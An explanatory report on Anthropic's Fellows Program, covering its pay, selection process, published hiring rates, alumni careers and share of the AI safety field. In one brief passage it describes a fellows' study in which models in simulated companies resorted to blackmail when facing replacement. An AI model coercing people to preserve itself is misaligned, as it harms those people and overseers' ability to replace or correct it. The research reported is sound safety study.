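# The Anthropic Fellows Program as a route to jobs at Anthropic

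## What is the Anthropic Fellows Program, and what does Anthropic say about hiring from it?

The Anthropic Fellows Program is a paid research fellowship. Engineers and researchers work full-time for about four months on a project with a mentor from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. Most projects are in AI safety, research to make AI systems less dangerous. Fellows start in groups called cohorts. Anthropic funds and mentors them but does not employ them or promise them jobs afterwards, though it has hired a large share of them. As of November 2026, Anthropic said the program had had more than 200 fellows since early 2025.

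### From pilot to regular cohorts

Anthropic announced the program in December 2024 as a pilot for 10 to 15 people. Its researchers had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the previous year, and it thought that many capable engineers wanted to work on safety but did not know how to get in. The pilot was to run for six months from March 2025, with a stipend of $2,100 a week. Fellows also shared a research budget of about $10,000 per person per month for computing time, human data and other costs. They met their mentors weekly but did not work from Anthropic's offices. They ran their experiments using open-source models and public paid interfaces, without access to the company's internal systems. Anthropic aimed for every fellow to finish as first or joint first author of a safety paper.

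Mentors pitch project ideas, and each fellow picks one and shapes it with the mentor. In one project that Anthropic describes, fellows had a model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers. A second model, trained only on those numbers, developed the same preference. In another, fellows put 16 leading models into simulated companies and found that models from several developers would resort to blackmail when they faced replacement.

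The fellowship has since become shorter and better paid. By January 2026 Anthropic was offering four months at $3,850 a week, with about $15,000 a month for compute, and was running several cohorts a year. In its newest posting, from late November 2026, which covers only the economics and policy track, Anthropic raised the stipend to $4,615 a week for the cohort starting in January 2027. That is more than twice the pilot's rate and equivalent to about $240,000 a year.

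Constellation, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that runs a research center for people working on AI safety, helps run the program. In the January 2026 round, it managed the applications and interviews as Anthropic's "official recruiting partner" and ran the Berkeley workspace that hosted fellows. Constellation lists placing people in high-impact roles "across the field" among its strategies, and the same team also supports the OpenAI Fellowship, named after one of Anthropic's main competitors. In Anthropic's UK posting of August 2025, the fellows' formal employer was a third organization, an outside "talent partner".

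### The wording on jobs

Anthropic has said in almost the same words from round to round that it does not guarantee that it will make any full-time offers to fellows, but the text around that statement has changed a good deal. The table shows the wording from the pilot to Anthropic's April 2026 posting for a new track in reinforcement learning, a method of training models by rewarding successful outputs.

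| Source and date | What accompanies the disclaimer | Whom Anthropic wants |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, December 2024 | Strong performance may show that a fellow would fit in; several staff started as outside collaborators | People excited to do safety research full-time, including after the fellowship |
| Anthropic, August 2025 | Past collaborations gave "substantial evidence that someone might be a good hire" | People excited to move into safety research who would be interested in a full-time role at Anthropic |
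| Anthropic, January 2026 | A figure for the share of past fellows who received offers; many more went on to safety work elsewhere | The same as in August 2025 |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | A range in place of the single figure | People excited to move into AI research, no longer safety research in particular, who would be interested in a role at Anthropic |

The biggest step came in August 2025, when Anthropic began describing the right applicant, from the round after the pilot on, as someone who would want a job at the company. Applicants to the pilot could treat a job there as a possible side effect. Anthropic lists interest in a job among the signs of a good fit, so it is not a strict requirement, and someone set on a university career could still apply. But the wording will tend to attract people who hope to stay, and any later count of fellows who stayed will partly reflect that.

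Anthropic's other aim, which dates from the program's original announcement, is to enlarge the pool of researchers. It argued there that the challenges ahead call for "a broader pool of researchers". Hiring a fellow can serve both aims, as when a physicist who would never otherwise have worked on AI safety joins an Anthropic safety team. But if the fellow would have worked on safety somewhere else anyway, hiring them doesn't enlarge the pool.

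Anthropic stated the hiring aim most bluntly in a 2025 job advertisement for someone to lead the program. The duties listed under "Recruiting & Talent Pipeline" included helping to place successful fellows in full-time roles "at Anthropic and other safety research organizations". Anthropic added that the fellows program "and similar programs" had recently led to a majority of the papers and new hires of its Alignment Science team, which does much of the company's safety research. That claim covers several programs, so it doesn't show how much came from the fellows program alone.

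### A long job trial

The August 2025 posting is also the best guide to how selection works, because Anthropic set out every stage:

1. Applicants sent in a form and named people who had worked with them.
2. They took a 90-minute coding test in Python while Anthropic collected written feedback from those references.
3. They had a 55-minute coding interview with no machine learning in it.
4. They spent 15 minutes discussing research ideas with a team lead from Alignment Science, and five hours on a take-home research project with a 30-minute review. Anthropic held calls with the references in parallel.

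This adds up to a little over eight hours, most of it spent alone on the take-home project. Only the last stage involves research.

Fellows chose projects and mentors in mid to late October and started with about two months of work. In mid-December Anthropic decided who would get another four months, "based on how well the collaboration is going". Eight weeks at 40 hours a week gave Anthropic 320 hours of work to observe, roughly forty times what the interviews had provided. The advertisement for a program lead lists designing "performance evaluation criteria for extensions" among the duties, which suggests that the December decision was a formal assessment. Fellows in later cohorts get four months from the start, with a possible extension.

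The fellowship lets Anthropic judge research ability directly. An interviewer can assess coding in an hour, but mostly not research ability, which lies in things like choosing the next experiment, noticing that an exciting result is really a bug, dropping an idea after six weeks of effort, and getting a paper finished. References can vouch for some of this, but the candidate picks them. A mentor sees it firsthand and may be the candidate's future colleague. This helps explain why Anthropic tells applicants that they need no PhD, publications or earlier machine learning experience. A company that will watch someone work for four months has less need of a CV, and the trial most helps people whose CVs would not have got them an interview.

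The trial costs Anthropic roughly $125,000 per fellow, not counting the mentor's time. *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026), an article on the technology jobs site Built In, puts the stipend at a little more than $65,000 over four months. Compute for the same period adds about $60,000. Anthropic owes fellows nothing further when the term ends. It usually gets research in return for this spending, and reports that over 65% of fellows have published work from their fellowship.

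The trial gives mentors little evidence of how fellows would cope with Anthropic's own code and systems, because fellows mostly work with outside tools. Mentors also supply many of the ideas, so a strong paper may owe a lot to the mentor's judgment.

The fellowship is also closed to many people who could take a full-time job at Anthropic. Fellows must already have the right to work in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, and must live in that country during the program. Anthropic does not sponsor visas for fellows. It does sponsor them for full-time staff, though not for every role, and has an immigration lawyer to help. So a researcher who needs a visa can apply for a permanent job and perhaps get sponsored, but cannot first spend four months showing a mentor what they can do. The pilot allowed people in other places case by case, and the August 2025 round was open to foreign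 students in the United States whose visas let them work full-time for a limited period.

Money and timing probably exclude others. Anthropic aimed the pilot at mid-career professionals, who often have the most to lose by leaving a steady job for a fixed term with no promise of a job afterward. The much higher stipend must help. But the program now also appeals to people starting their careers. In September 2026, the careers service of USC Viterbi, an engineering school in Los Angeles, recommended it especially to students graduating that December (USC Viterbi, 2026).

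### The 2026 expansion

In January 2026 there were two closely related programs, one for safety and one for security. Anthropic ran them in partnership and told people to apply to only one. By April it had turned them into a single program with five workstreams, or tracks:

- AI safety
- AI security
- machine learning systems and performance, which is engineering to make models train and run efficiently
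- reinforcement learning
- economics and societal impacts, which by September had become the Anthropic Institute Fellows, with a focus on economics and policy

Applicants could state a preference, but Anthropic would by default consider them for every track.

The program's stated purpose also changed, from "accelerate AI safety research and foster research talent" in January to "foster AI research and engineering talent" by April. Anthropic still wanted fellows who cared about making AI safe and beneficial, but it no longer asked specifically for people motivated by reducing catastrophic risks. At least in the reinforcement learning posting, the program had broadened from safety research to AI research in general.

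In practice, the change means that track includes both safety work and capabilities work, which is research to make AI systems more capable. Some safety projects involve building training environments (practice tasks with a built-in way of scoring the model's attempts) for safety-related tasks. One capabilities project is to build environments that improve Claude's abilities in the fellow's own field of expertise. People disagree about whether a program with roots in safety should do capabilities work.

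Anthropic soon began to administer the two kinds of work separately. In April, Constellation handled all applications. By June, Anthropic had added that Constellation supports the fellows who work on safety and security, while Anthropic itself supports those on "capabilities-focused projects". All applicants still used one portal, but Anthropic said it was working to separate the applications in future rounds. It didn't say why in the posting, but presumably Constellation, a nonprofit devoted to AI safety, would rather not run a program that makes models more capable. By late November the two were partly separate. Applicants for the economics and policy track applied through Anthropic's own posting, and the shared workspace was in San Francisco instead of Berkeley or London.

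### Two better-paid programs

In October 2026 Anthropic opened a separate fellowship for people from philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy and law. Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* posting offers $100,000 to $167,000 for four months, from January 12 to May 8, 2027. Annualized, even the bottom of that range is about a quarter more than the main program's newest stipend. Candidates need a finished or nearly finished PhD, or equivalent research experience. Crawford (2026), in *Conceptual Research Fellowships at Anthropic*, shared the call on a blog for law professors twelve days before the deadline.

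This fellowship has a different purpose from the original program. Anthropic wants experts to "evaluate, improve, and apply Claude's capabilities in their field", for example by writing hard ethical cases or regulatory problems to test the model. These fellows get access to internal evaluation tools, so they work more closely with the company's own systems than the pilot's fellows did. The visa rule is the same, and an outside firm is again the formal employer. The program description does not mention full-time jobs afterwards.

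The Anthropic Residency is for established people: professors in quantitative subjects, founders of technical companies and senior engineers. Anthropic took applications until November 22, 2026, and says this round builds on the Fellows Program. Residents stay for six weeks, three months or six months, are paid at a rate equivalent to $350,000 to $500,000 a year, and also need no background in machine learning. Jobmeerkat's *Anthropic Research Resident* (2026), a summary of the London advertisement, lists pay of £265,000 to £375,000 a year and a shorter selection process, with a recruiter screening, a technical assessment, a research discussion and a reference check. The teams involved work on areas including safety, security, machine learning systems and reinforcement learning.

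Anthropic says it wants every resident to be able to continue working full-time in AI research, "whether at Anthropic or elsewhere". Applicants may do a short residency remotely, but Anthropic warns them in the same announcement that most of its full-time research roles require a move to San Francisco.

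## How many fellows has Anthropic hired?

Anthropic has probably hired about 70 fellows as of autumn 2026. It has never published a count, but it says on its program page that more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025 and that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined the company. Multiplying those figures gives about 70. Both are lower bounds and they may not cover the same people, so a fair range is 50 to 90.

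### The published figures

Anthropic has given four hiring figures in about a year, all in announcements or recruiting material, where a high number helps to attract applicants.

The earliest figure dates from December 11, 2025, when Anthropic posted on X about the pilot cohort. Anthropic has since rewritten its program page, so the best surviving record is second-hand. According to *Anthropic AI Fellows Program* (2025), an item on the cryptocurrency news site Blockchain.News, Anthropic had hired 40% of the cohort full-time, and 80% of the cohort had published their research as papers. Most of the item is generic market commentary, and it dates the program's expansion to 2025 in one place and 2026 in another. But Blockchain.News gave the same percentages in another write-up that links to Anthropic's post, so they are probably right.

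| Date and source | Hiring figure | Fellows counted | Publication figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025, X post as recorded by Blockchain.News | 40% "have joined Anthropic full-time" | First cohort | 80% published papers |
| January 2026, Anthropic's posting | "over 40% of fellows received a full-time offer" | Previous cohorts | Over 80% produced papers |
| Spring 2026, Anthropic's range as reported by Rumage in June | 25 to 50 percent "received an offer to work full-time" | Previous cohorts | More than 80% of the first cohort produced papers |
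| Autumn 2026, Anthropic's program page | Over 35% "subsequently joined Anthropic" to work full-time on AI safety | Past cohorts | Over 65% have published work |

The program page has no date, but Anthropic probably wrote the text between August 2026, the date of a paper mentioned there, and the application deadline of October 18.

### Offers and hires

It is tempting to read down the table and see a trend. But in January and the spring Anthropic counted offers, while in December and the autumn it counted people who had joined. A fellow can turn down an offer to start a PhD, found a company or work for a competitor. The two rates are related like this:

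**hiring rate = offer rate × acceptance rate**

The acceptance rate is the share of offers that fellows accept. In a hypothetical cohort of 50 fellows, if Anthropic makes offers to 20 and 16 accept, the offer rate is 40%, the acceptance rate is 80%, and the hiring rate is 0.40 × 0.80 = 32%. Comparing one year's offer rate with the next year's hiring rate could therefore make it look as if Anthropic had cut back even if nothing had changed.

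The real figures could work the same way. If, in every cohort, Anthropic had made offers to 42% of fellows and 85% of those had accepted, it would have hired 35.7% of fellows. It would then be true both that "over 40%" received offers and that "over 35%" joined.

If over 35% of fellows joined Anthropic and at most 50% got offers, then more than 70% of the offers led to a hire. This is a rough minimum, because it assumes that the spring range also held for cohorts that finished later and that Anthropic counts late offers the same way in both figures. A high acceptance rate would not be surprising, since Anthropic asks for applicants who would be interested in working there.

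The figures also come from groups of very different sizes. If Anthropic kept to its plan of 10 to 15 people for the pilot, 40% is four to six hires, and one more or one fewer would change the rate by seven to ten percentage points.

In January Anthropic referred to "previous cohorts", but it was probably relying mostly on results from the pilot. The next cohort had started only in October 2025 and had just passed its two-month review. Rumage also attributes the paper rate of more than 80% to the first cohort alone. Anthropic used the same "over 40%" sentence in its January posting for AI security fellows, which was then a separate program. The figure given to security applicants was therefore probably based on a dozen or so people from the safety program.

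"Over 35%" is also imprecise. It might mean 36% or 39%, though presumably not 40%, because Anthropic would then have said so. The spring range is even less precise. It most likely runs from the cohort with the lowest offer rate to the one with the highest, in which case the overall rate could be almost anywhere in between, depending on how many people were in each cohort. It could also be a range across workstreams.

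### From percentages to people

Thirty-five percent of 200 is 70. The true count could easily be higher. If the exact figures were 39% and 220, for example, it would be 86. Read literally, the 35% also excludes any fellows Anthropic hired for non-safety work, who would add to the count.

There are stronger reasons to think the number might be lower. The 200 are people who have participated, while the 35% hiring share covers only past cohorts. Anthropic had scheduled four-month cohorts to start in May and July 2026, which would have finished around September and November, so some of the 200 were probably still fellows when Anthropic wrote the page. If, hypothetically, 50 of them were, the 35% would apply to 150 people and give about 53 hires.

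Some fellows may also have left early, at the two-month review in December 2025. Anthropic does not say whether it includes them when calculating the share of fellows it hired.

Fellows also don't always start a job right after finishing. Someone whose fellowship ended in September might still be interviewing in October, or might go back to finish a degree first. The number of hires from the existing 200 will therefore keep rising for a while, and 35% probably understates the share of recent fellows who will end up at Anthropic.

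Little of this evidence applies to the newer workstreams. The reinforcement learning track was so new that few if any of its fellows can have finished by the time of the autumn figure, so 35% isn't a reliable estimate of the odds for applicants to that track. Anthropic might hire a larger share of them, because the work is closer to its products, or a smaller share.

### Did the hiring rate fall as the program grew?

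The program has grown quickly. If the pilot had 15 people, at least 185 have joined since. That would average about 60 people in each of the October 2025, May 2026 and July 2026 cohorts, or fewer if there were other cohorts.

The hiring rate is likely to fall in a program that grows this fast, because Anthropic's safety teams have limited openings, mentors have limited time, and the strongest applicants may have come first. The change from 40% to "over 35%" looks like this kind of fall. These two figures can at least be compared, since both count people who joined.

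But the gap amounts to about one hire, which is not good evidence that the hiring rate fell. Suppose the pilot had 15 fellows and Anthropic hired six. Subtracting them from the total of 70 hires among 200 fellows leaves 64 among 185, or 34.6%. At that rate, Anthropic would have hired about five people from the pilot instead of six. Chance alone could easily explain the difference, because if every fellow had a 35% chance of being hired, a cohort of 15 would produce six or more hires over 40% of the time. Fellows in the later cohorts have also had less time to be hired.

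The spring range is better evidence that the rate varied. At least 40% of the pilot cohort must have had offers, since 40% joined. If the range runs across cohorts, the 25% figure therefore belongs to a later one, and Anthropic was either much less keen on that group or had fewer jobs open when it finished. But over 35% of all past fellows joined, so other cohorts must have had considerably higher rates. The rate seems to have risen and fallen rather than declined steadily.

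The publication rate was 80% for the pilot cohort and over 65% for all fellows. Excluding the pilot's 15 fellows, 12 of whom published, leaves 118 published fellows out of 185, or 64%. The later fellows were therefore about 16 points behind the pilot on publishing, compared with about five points on hiring.

Timing probably explains some of this. Anthropic limits its hiring figure to past cohorts, but it gives the 65% for "fellows", which may include people who were still working on their projects. Papers also take months to write up after the experiments end. The pilot ran for six months, while fellows in 2026 got four. Chance could also play a part, since if each fellow in a cohort of 15 had a 65% chance of publishing, 12 or more would publish about one time in six.

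On the other hand, Anthropic seems to have loosened its definition. In January it counted fellows who "produced papers", and by autumn it counted those who had "published work", which could include a blog post or a software release. The looser definition should have raised the share, but the share fell. It seems more likely than not that the later fellows had published less by that date, and the shorter fellowship is an obvious reason. This doesn't mean that they were weaker researchers or that Anthropic was less interested in hiring them.

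### Seventy people in a company of 5,300

Anthropic (2026) announced on October 26 that it had filed to sell shares to the public. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), the filing lists about 5,300 employees as of September 30, 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024.

Seventy former fellows would be about 1.3% of that workforce and 1.6% of the company's net growth of about 4,360 people over the period. Their share of everyone Anthropic hired would be smaller still, because that total includes people who have since left. The program is therefore a very small source of staff for the company as a whole.

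For safety research, it is more useful to compare former fellows with the number of safety researchers, because the 5,300 employees include salespeople and lawyers. If Anthropic had 300 safety researchers, a made-up figure, 70 former fellows would be almost a quarter of them. Anthropic has credited the fellows program and similar ones with most of the recent hires on its Alignment Science team, so former fellows may make up a large share of that team.

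Anthropic's growth may also explain why the hiring rate held up. Its workforce became 5.6 times as large in 21 months, probably growing at least as fast as the cohorts did. If Anthropic had stayed at 940 people, it would have struggled to hire a third of each new cohort. The rate could drop quickly if the company stopped growing while the cohorts stayed large.

At roughly $125,000 per fellow, and with 35% of fellows joining, Anthropic spends about $357,000 for each one it hires, not counting mentors' time. That is a lot to spend on recruiting, but it is small compared with what Anthropic spends on staff. EconoTimes reports personnel expenses of $3.152 billion for the first half of 2026, including stock. Even divided among all 5,300 people employed in September, that is almost $600,000 each for six months. Recruiting a researcher through the fellowship costs less than employing an average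 member of staff for four months, so Anthropic could afford the program even if it hired far fewer than 35% of fellows.

### What Anthropic has not published

A few basic numbers would replace most of the estimates above. Anthropic has not published:

- the actual size of each cohort
- offers and hires for each cohort and workstream
- the share of offers that fellows accept
- how long after the fellowship people join, and in what jobs
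- how many of them still work there

Anthropic counts fellows who joined, including any who have since left, so without a retention figure we can't tell how many still work there. Even the pilot's fellows had finished the program only about a year before Anthropic published its latest figure.

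## Where do the fellows whom Anthropic does not hire go?

Most fellows whom Anthropic does not hire probably stay in AI safety, at nonprofits, universities, government institutes and other AI companies. Anthropic has not published where they went, and only a handful of fellows have careers that are easy to follow in public. Most of the evidence therefore comes from similar programs, whose alumni have spread across the field.

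### "Many more"

Anthropic says only that it has "supported many more fellows to work full-time on safety at other organizations". It doesn't name the organizations or give a number.

"Many more" could mean more than the 70 or so fellows who joined Anthropic, in which case over 70% of fellows went into safety jobs somewhere. Or it could just mean many others, perhaps only 20 or 30. "Supported" is also vague and could cover anything from a mentor's reference to months of extra funding.

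Anthropic was already writing of "many more" in January 2026, but it can't have meant a lot of people then. At most about nine of the pilot's fellows had not joined the company, and perhaps a few people had left the next cohort at its December review. The claim is more believable now that well over 100 fellows have not joined the company, although some are still in the program. It is also stricter, because Anthropic used to credit these people with "great work on safety" and now says they work on it full-time.

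### Five former fellows

Public pages show what five former fellows did next. Three appear to have joined Anthropic and two are at universities.

Minh Le and Alex Cloud led *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), the study in which a preference for owls spread between models. The paper lists both under the fellows program. Le was an independent researcher before the fellowship and now works full-time at Anthropic, according to the notes to a podcast episode, *Inside the Viral Subliminal Learning AI Paper with author Minh Le*. Cloud has a PhD in statistics and used to do applied research at Amazon and Riot Games. He is now on Anthropic's Alignment Science team, according to *Alex Cloud*, a profile from MATS, an independent AI safety fellowship in Berkeley and London.

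Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski built an open-source library for tracing the steps inside a model that lead to its output, and Anthropic credited both as fellows. Hanna was a fellow in Berkeley from March to September 2025, won a PhD fellowship from Google that October, and is still a PhD student at the University of Amsterdam. In January 2026 a major machine learning conference accepted a separate paper that Hanna had written with Emmanuel Ameisen, one of the two Anthropic researchers who supervised the work on the library.

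Piotrowski's case is less certain. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025) lists Piotrowski's affiliation as Anthropic and Hanna's as Amsterdam. Both had worked on the library as fellows, so the difference suggests that Piotrowski had taken a job at Anthropic by November 2025, though an affiliation on a paper doesn't prove employment.

The fifth is a computer science PhD student at Berkeley who worked on AI agent security as a fellow and has since been looking for a research job in industry.

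None of the five is at another frontier lab, a nonprofit, a government institute or a start-up, but five people are too few to show that other fellows avoid those places. They are also too few to show that Anthropic hires 60% of fellows, although three of the five joined. If the true rate were 35%, even a random sample of five would include three or more hires about a quarter of the time.

This sample is far from random. Most fellows' names become public through papers, and up to 35% of fellows had published nothing by autumn 2026. Anthropic also showcases the projects that went best, which are the most likely to have led to an offer. A fellow who left for an ordinary software job or a secretive start-up would be much harder to find. Le, Cloud, Hanna and Piotrowski all seem to have been in the pilot, from which Anthropic hired perhaps four to six people. If Piotrowski was one of them, these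 three make up at least half of that group, and they show very little about the much larger cohorts that followed.

Even organizations that follow their alumni lose track of them. Kai Fronsdal is a researcher who worked on Petri, a tool for testing how models behave. In MATS's profile of him, the entry on his time since then reads, "Published Petri @ Anthropic. Not sure if he works there."

### What similar programs report

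Two similar fellowships publish the share of their alumni who work anywhere in AI safety. One is Astra, which Constellation runs itself, with mentors from about 15 organizations. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* page puts the share of the first cohort now in full-time safety roles at over 80%. It names seven employers:

- two nonprofits, Redwood Research and METR
- three frontier labs: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind
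- two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute

Constellation doesn't say how many people were in that cohort, how many went to each employer, or how it found out. It says it expects many fellows to join organizations taking part in Astra. Aryan Bhatt, for example, had a mentor from Redwood Research and now runs a team there, and Michael Chen worked with METR during the fellowship and joined its policy team immediately afterwards. Like Anthropic's program, Astra is a long job trial, but a fellow whose mentor has no opening has other possible employers nearby.

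MATS has published more about what its alumni do next. In 2024 it surveyed alumni of its first four programs, and 78% of those who replied were working on alignment, meaning research to make AI systems do what people intend. This included 49% who had a job or internship in alignment and 29% who were doing research independently, which may be a funded project or something to do between jobs. One alum wrote that they had applied for safety positions for years and found short-term grants too stressful.

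Only 46% of alumni answered the survey, or 72 of about 157. About 56 of those 72 (78%) were doing safety work. The share among all alumni would be 36% if none of the others were doing safety work, and 90% if all of them were. It is probably below 78%, because people who have left a field have less reason to fill in a survey about it.

It matters what alumni do at a frontier lab, because some of them work on capabilities. Three alumni said in the survey that they did capabilities work, though two of them replied too late to be included in the statistics. Two of the three were at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text, and one of those two also did alignment work.

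MATS doesn't explain how it calculated its later figures. In its call for applicants for summer 2026, it said that about 80% of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security and that around 10% had co-founded safety start-ups, among them Apollo Research. By September 2026 MATS had lowered the 80% to 75%. The share may have fallen, but the change could also reflect rounding or MATS's new description of the field as "alignment, transparency, and security". Another 185 people had also taken part by then, many of whom had had little time to find a job. MATS funds most of its fellows for a further six to 12 months, and it doesn't say whether it counts fellows with this funding as working in the field.

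A researcher outside these programs has compiled a broader dataset of 647 participants and alumni from nine fellowships, including MATS but not Astra or Anthropic's program. He estimated that about 4.5% of them (around 30 people) worked at frontier labs outside the teams explicitly devoted to safety. He made the estimate quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and his own judgment to decide who worked in safety, and he warned that such results were only a rough guide. Some of the 647 were still in their fellowships. If the estimate is anywhere near right, few people go from these programs into capabilities work at the labs, but it doesn't show how many join the labs' safety teams.

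### Why the percentages can't be ranked

Anthropic's 35% and Astra's 80% measure different things, so they don't show that Astra is more than twice as good at getting people jobs.

| Source and date | Share | Who is counted | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Over 35% | Fellows from past cohorts | Joining Anthropic to work full-time on safety |
| Constellation, for Astra | Over 80% | First cohort | A full-time safety role at any organization |
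| MATS, 2024 | 78% | 72 alumni who answered a survey | A job or internship in alignment, or independent research |
| MATS, for summer 2026 applicants | About 80% | Alumni; 446 fellows to date | Working directly in AI safety or security |
| MATS, September 2026 | 75% | Alumni; 631 participants to date | Working in alignment, transparency and security |

Astra's 80% includes fellows who take jobs at other organizations, such as METR, while Anthropic's figure counts only the fellows Anthropic hires. For the Anthropic program to match Astra's figure, another 45% of its fellows would need safety jobs elsewhere, or about seven in ten of those Anthropic didn't hire. That seems achievable, given how many alumni of the other programs stay in the field.

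Whether Hanna counts as a success depends on the definition. As a PhD student who studies the inner workings of language models, Hanna would probably count as one in the MATS survey. It is unclear whether Constellation would call that a full-time safety role. In Anthropic's hiring figure, Hanna counts the same as someone who left AI altogether.

The programs also admit different people. MATS accepts all nationalities, and about half its fellows are international. Constellation helps Astra fellows with visas. Anthropic requires fellows to already have the right to work, which should make it easier for them to take a job in the same country afterwards. So even if every program used the same definition, a gap between them could be due to whom they admit.

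### Movement between fellowships

Some fellows go on to another fellowship instead of a job. In the dataset of nine programs, 72 people (11.1%) did another fellowship afterwards, and 80 (12.4%) had done one before. The share who did another afterwards was 6.9% for MATS and 20.2% for ERA. A second fellowship could mean that someone couldn't find a job, or that changing careers takes more than three or four months.

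At least some work in Anthropic's program involves people from MATS. Winnie Xiao, Cole Killian and colleagues measured how much money AI agents could steal by exploiting flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. They credited Xiao and Killian, the two lead authors, to "MATS and the Anthropic Fellows program", which could mean that both belonged to both programs or that each belonged to one. MATS names only Xiao as its fellow on the study, which fits the second reading a little better. Anthropic describes another paper, on the personas that language models adopt, as the work of both programs. These shared projects don't show that anyone finished one fellowship and then started the other.

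Fronsdal's career looks more like a move from MATS to the Anthropic Fellows Program. He was in the summer 2024 MATS cohort and later worked on Petri, which Anthropic lists among its fellows' published work. Such a move would make financial sense, because MATS pays $1,250 a week, about a third of the $3,850 that Anthropic was offering in January 2026, although MATS also provides housing and meals.

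The programs also share mentors. Anthropic staff mentor one MATS stream, and MATS says that fellows from it often end up at Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI. Nina Panickssery joined Anthropic after a MATS fellowship in 2023, and by January 2026 Anthropic was listing her as a possible mentor for its own fellows. Joe Benton of Anthropic was on the same list. Astra also lists him as a mentor and notes that he takes part through Anthropic's own fellowship. So an applicant Anthropic turns down for its fellowship may still work with an Anthropic researcher, and a fellow it doesn't hire already knows people who work with other employers.

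### A rival's fellowship in the same building

In April, OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot Safety Fellowship running from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. Its design is close to Anthropic's. Fellows get a mentor, a monthly stipend and support for computing costs, and OpenAI expects each of them to produce substantial work, such as a paper or a dataset. They have no access to OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI offers them a workspace in Berkeley "alongside other fellows at Constellation", and applicants send questions to a Constellation email address.

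The Constellation team that supports Anthropic's and OpenAI's fellows also supports Astra's. Its Berkeley center has more than 300 visitors a week and offers shared daily meals and weekly seminars. A safety fellow working there under an Anthropic mentor could easily get to know OpenAI's mentors and fellows, along with people from Redwood Research and METR. For a fellow without an offer from Anthropic, this is probably worth more than any formal job-search help, since other employers can ask people in the same building about the fellow's work. It also gives OpenAI a chance to recruit people whose training Anthropic paid for.

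It is unknown whether OpenAI has done so. None of the five fellows above went there, and OpenAI's first fellows will not finish until February 2027.

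## Does the program add safety researchers or concentrate them at one company?

The program probably does both. Some fellows came from outside AI safety and others were already in or near it, but Anthropic has not published how many were in each group. The answer matters beyond Anthropic because the 70 or so fellows it has hired could equal almost a tenth of the number of people who do technical safety work full-time.

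### Adding a researcher or moving one

The answer depends on what the fellows would have done without the program. An engineer who would have stayed at a bank adds one person to the field by joining an Anthropic safety team, but for someone who would otherwise have gone to METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, the program only changes where they work.

The same hiring rate could add many safety researchers or mostly move them to Anthropic from other organizations, depending on what the fellows would have done without the program. Suppose Anthropic hires 18 fellows from a cohort of 50, a rate of 36%. If 15 of the 18 would otherwise have stayed in ordinary software jobs, the hires add 15 people to safety research. If 15 would have joined other safety organizations, the hires add only three. If ten of the 32 fellows Anthropic doesn't hire get safety jobs elsewhere that they could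 not have got without the fellowship, the program adds ten more people.

Anthropic's recruiting suggests a mixture of newcomers and people with experience in the field. Its posting for cohorts from July 2026 invited people "regardless of previous experience", but also said that strong candidates might have experience in one of the program's research areas.

The evidence from the few fellows whose careers are public is also mixed. Michael Hanna was already doing a PhD on the inner workings of language models, and Kai Fronsdal, who seems to have been a fellow, had been through MATS. Both would probably have worked in or near AI safety anyway. Alex Cloud, who came from applied research in industry, looks more like someone the program brought into the field, though MATS also has a profile of Cloud and may deserve some of the credit.

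Timing makes it even harder to count the researchers the program adds. Someone who would have moved into safety in 2028 but starts in 2026 because of the fellowship adds two years of safety work rather than a whole career.

The answer also depends on whether an organization that loses a candidate to Anthropic can find another. By one estimate from spring 2026, between 2,000 and 2,500 people would finish AI safety research fellowships that year. Organizations were short of senior people to supervise them, so many capable juniors were competing for few openings. If Anthropic hires a fellow whom METR wanted, METR can offer the job to the next person on its list, who might otherwise have left the field. The field then still gains a person, although METR may get a slightly weaker candidate.

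Experienced researchers have few substitutes, so a fellowship aimed at people entering the field probably hurts other organizations less than Anthropic's ordinary hiring of senior staff does.

### How much of the field is 70 people?

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) gives the most detailed estimate of the field's size. It lists 68 active organizations doing technical safety work in September 2025 and puts their combined staff at the equivalent of 620 full-time people, compared with an estimate of about 300 in 2022. A curve fitted to the data gives a growth rate of 21% a year.

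At that rate the field would have reached about 750 people by September 2026, and 70 former fellows would make up about 9% of it. Their share would be 7% to 12% for the plausible range of 50 to 90 hires. The field would have grown by about 130 people over the year, so Anthropic's hires from this program would equal more than half of that growth, though some of those fellows were already in the field.

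Seventy people is also more than the combined technical staff of three nonprofits in McAleese's data, where METR had 31, Apollo Research 19 and Redwood Research ten. If a third of the fellows Anthropic hired would otherwise have gone to organizations like these, that is about 23 people, more than twice Redwood's technical staff.

These shares are probably too high, because McAleese almost certainly undercounted. McAleese used an AI research tool to find organizations and then checked their websites. Readers pointed out that this misses academics who work on safety outside safety organizations, and that dozens of other organizations were absent. The count also includes some duplicates (Apart Research appears twice, with ten staff and with 40), but the omissions are probably larger. If the field had 1,500 people, 70 would be less than 5% of it.

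The numbers for frontier labs look especially low. McAleese listed 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Anthropic has since hired more than 40 people from the fellows program alone.

Olson (2026) wrote in a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, that the people making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". Olson's count was about 373 people at four labs, with around 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves about 170 for Anthropic and the fourth lab together. OpenAI is unlikely to have gone from 15 safety staff to 200 in six months, so McAleese and Olson must have used very different definitions. Any figure for Anthropic's share of the field depends heavily on the definition used.

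### Does Anthropic already have too many?

Most of the argument about concentration is about Anthropic in general. Much of it would apply if the fellows program had never existed.

A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers write, said that more than half of the "talent-weighted" safety people in effective altruism work at Anthropic. "Talent-weighted" means that abler people count for more. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many safety researchers have come from it.

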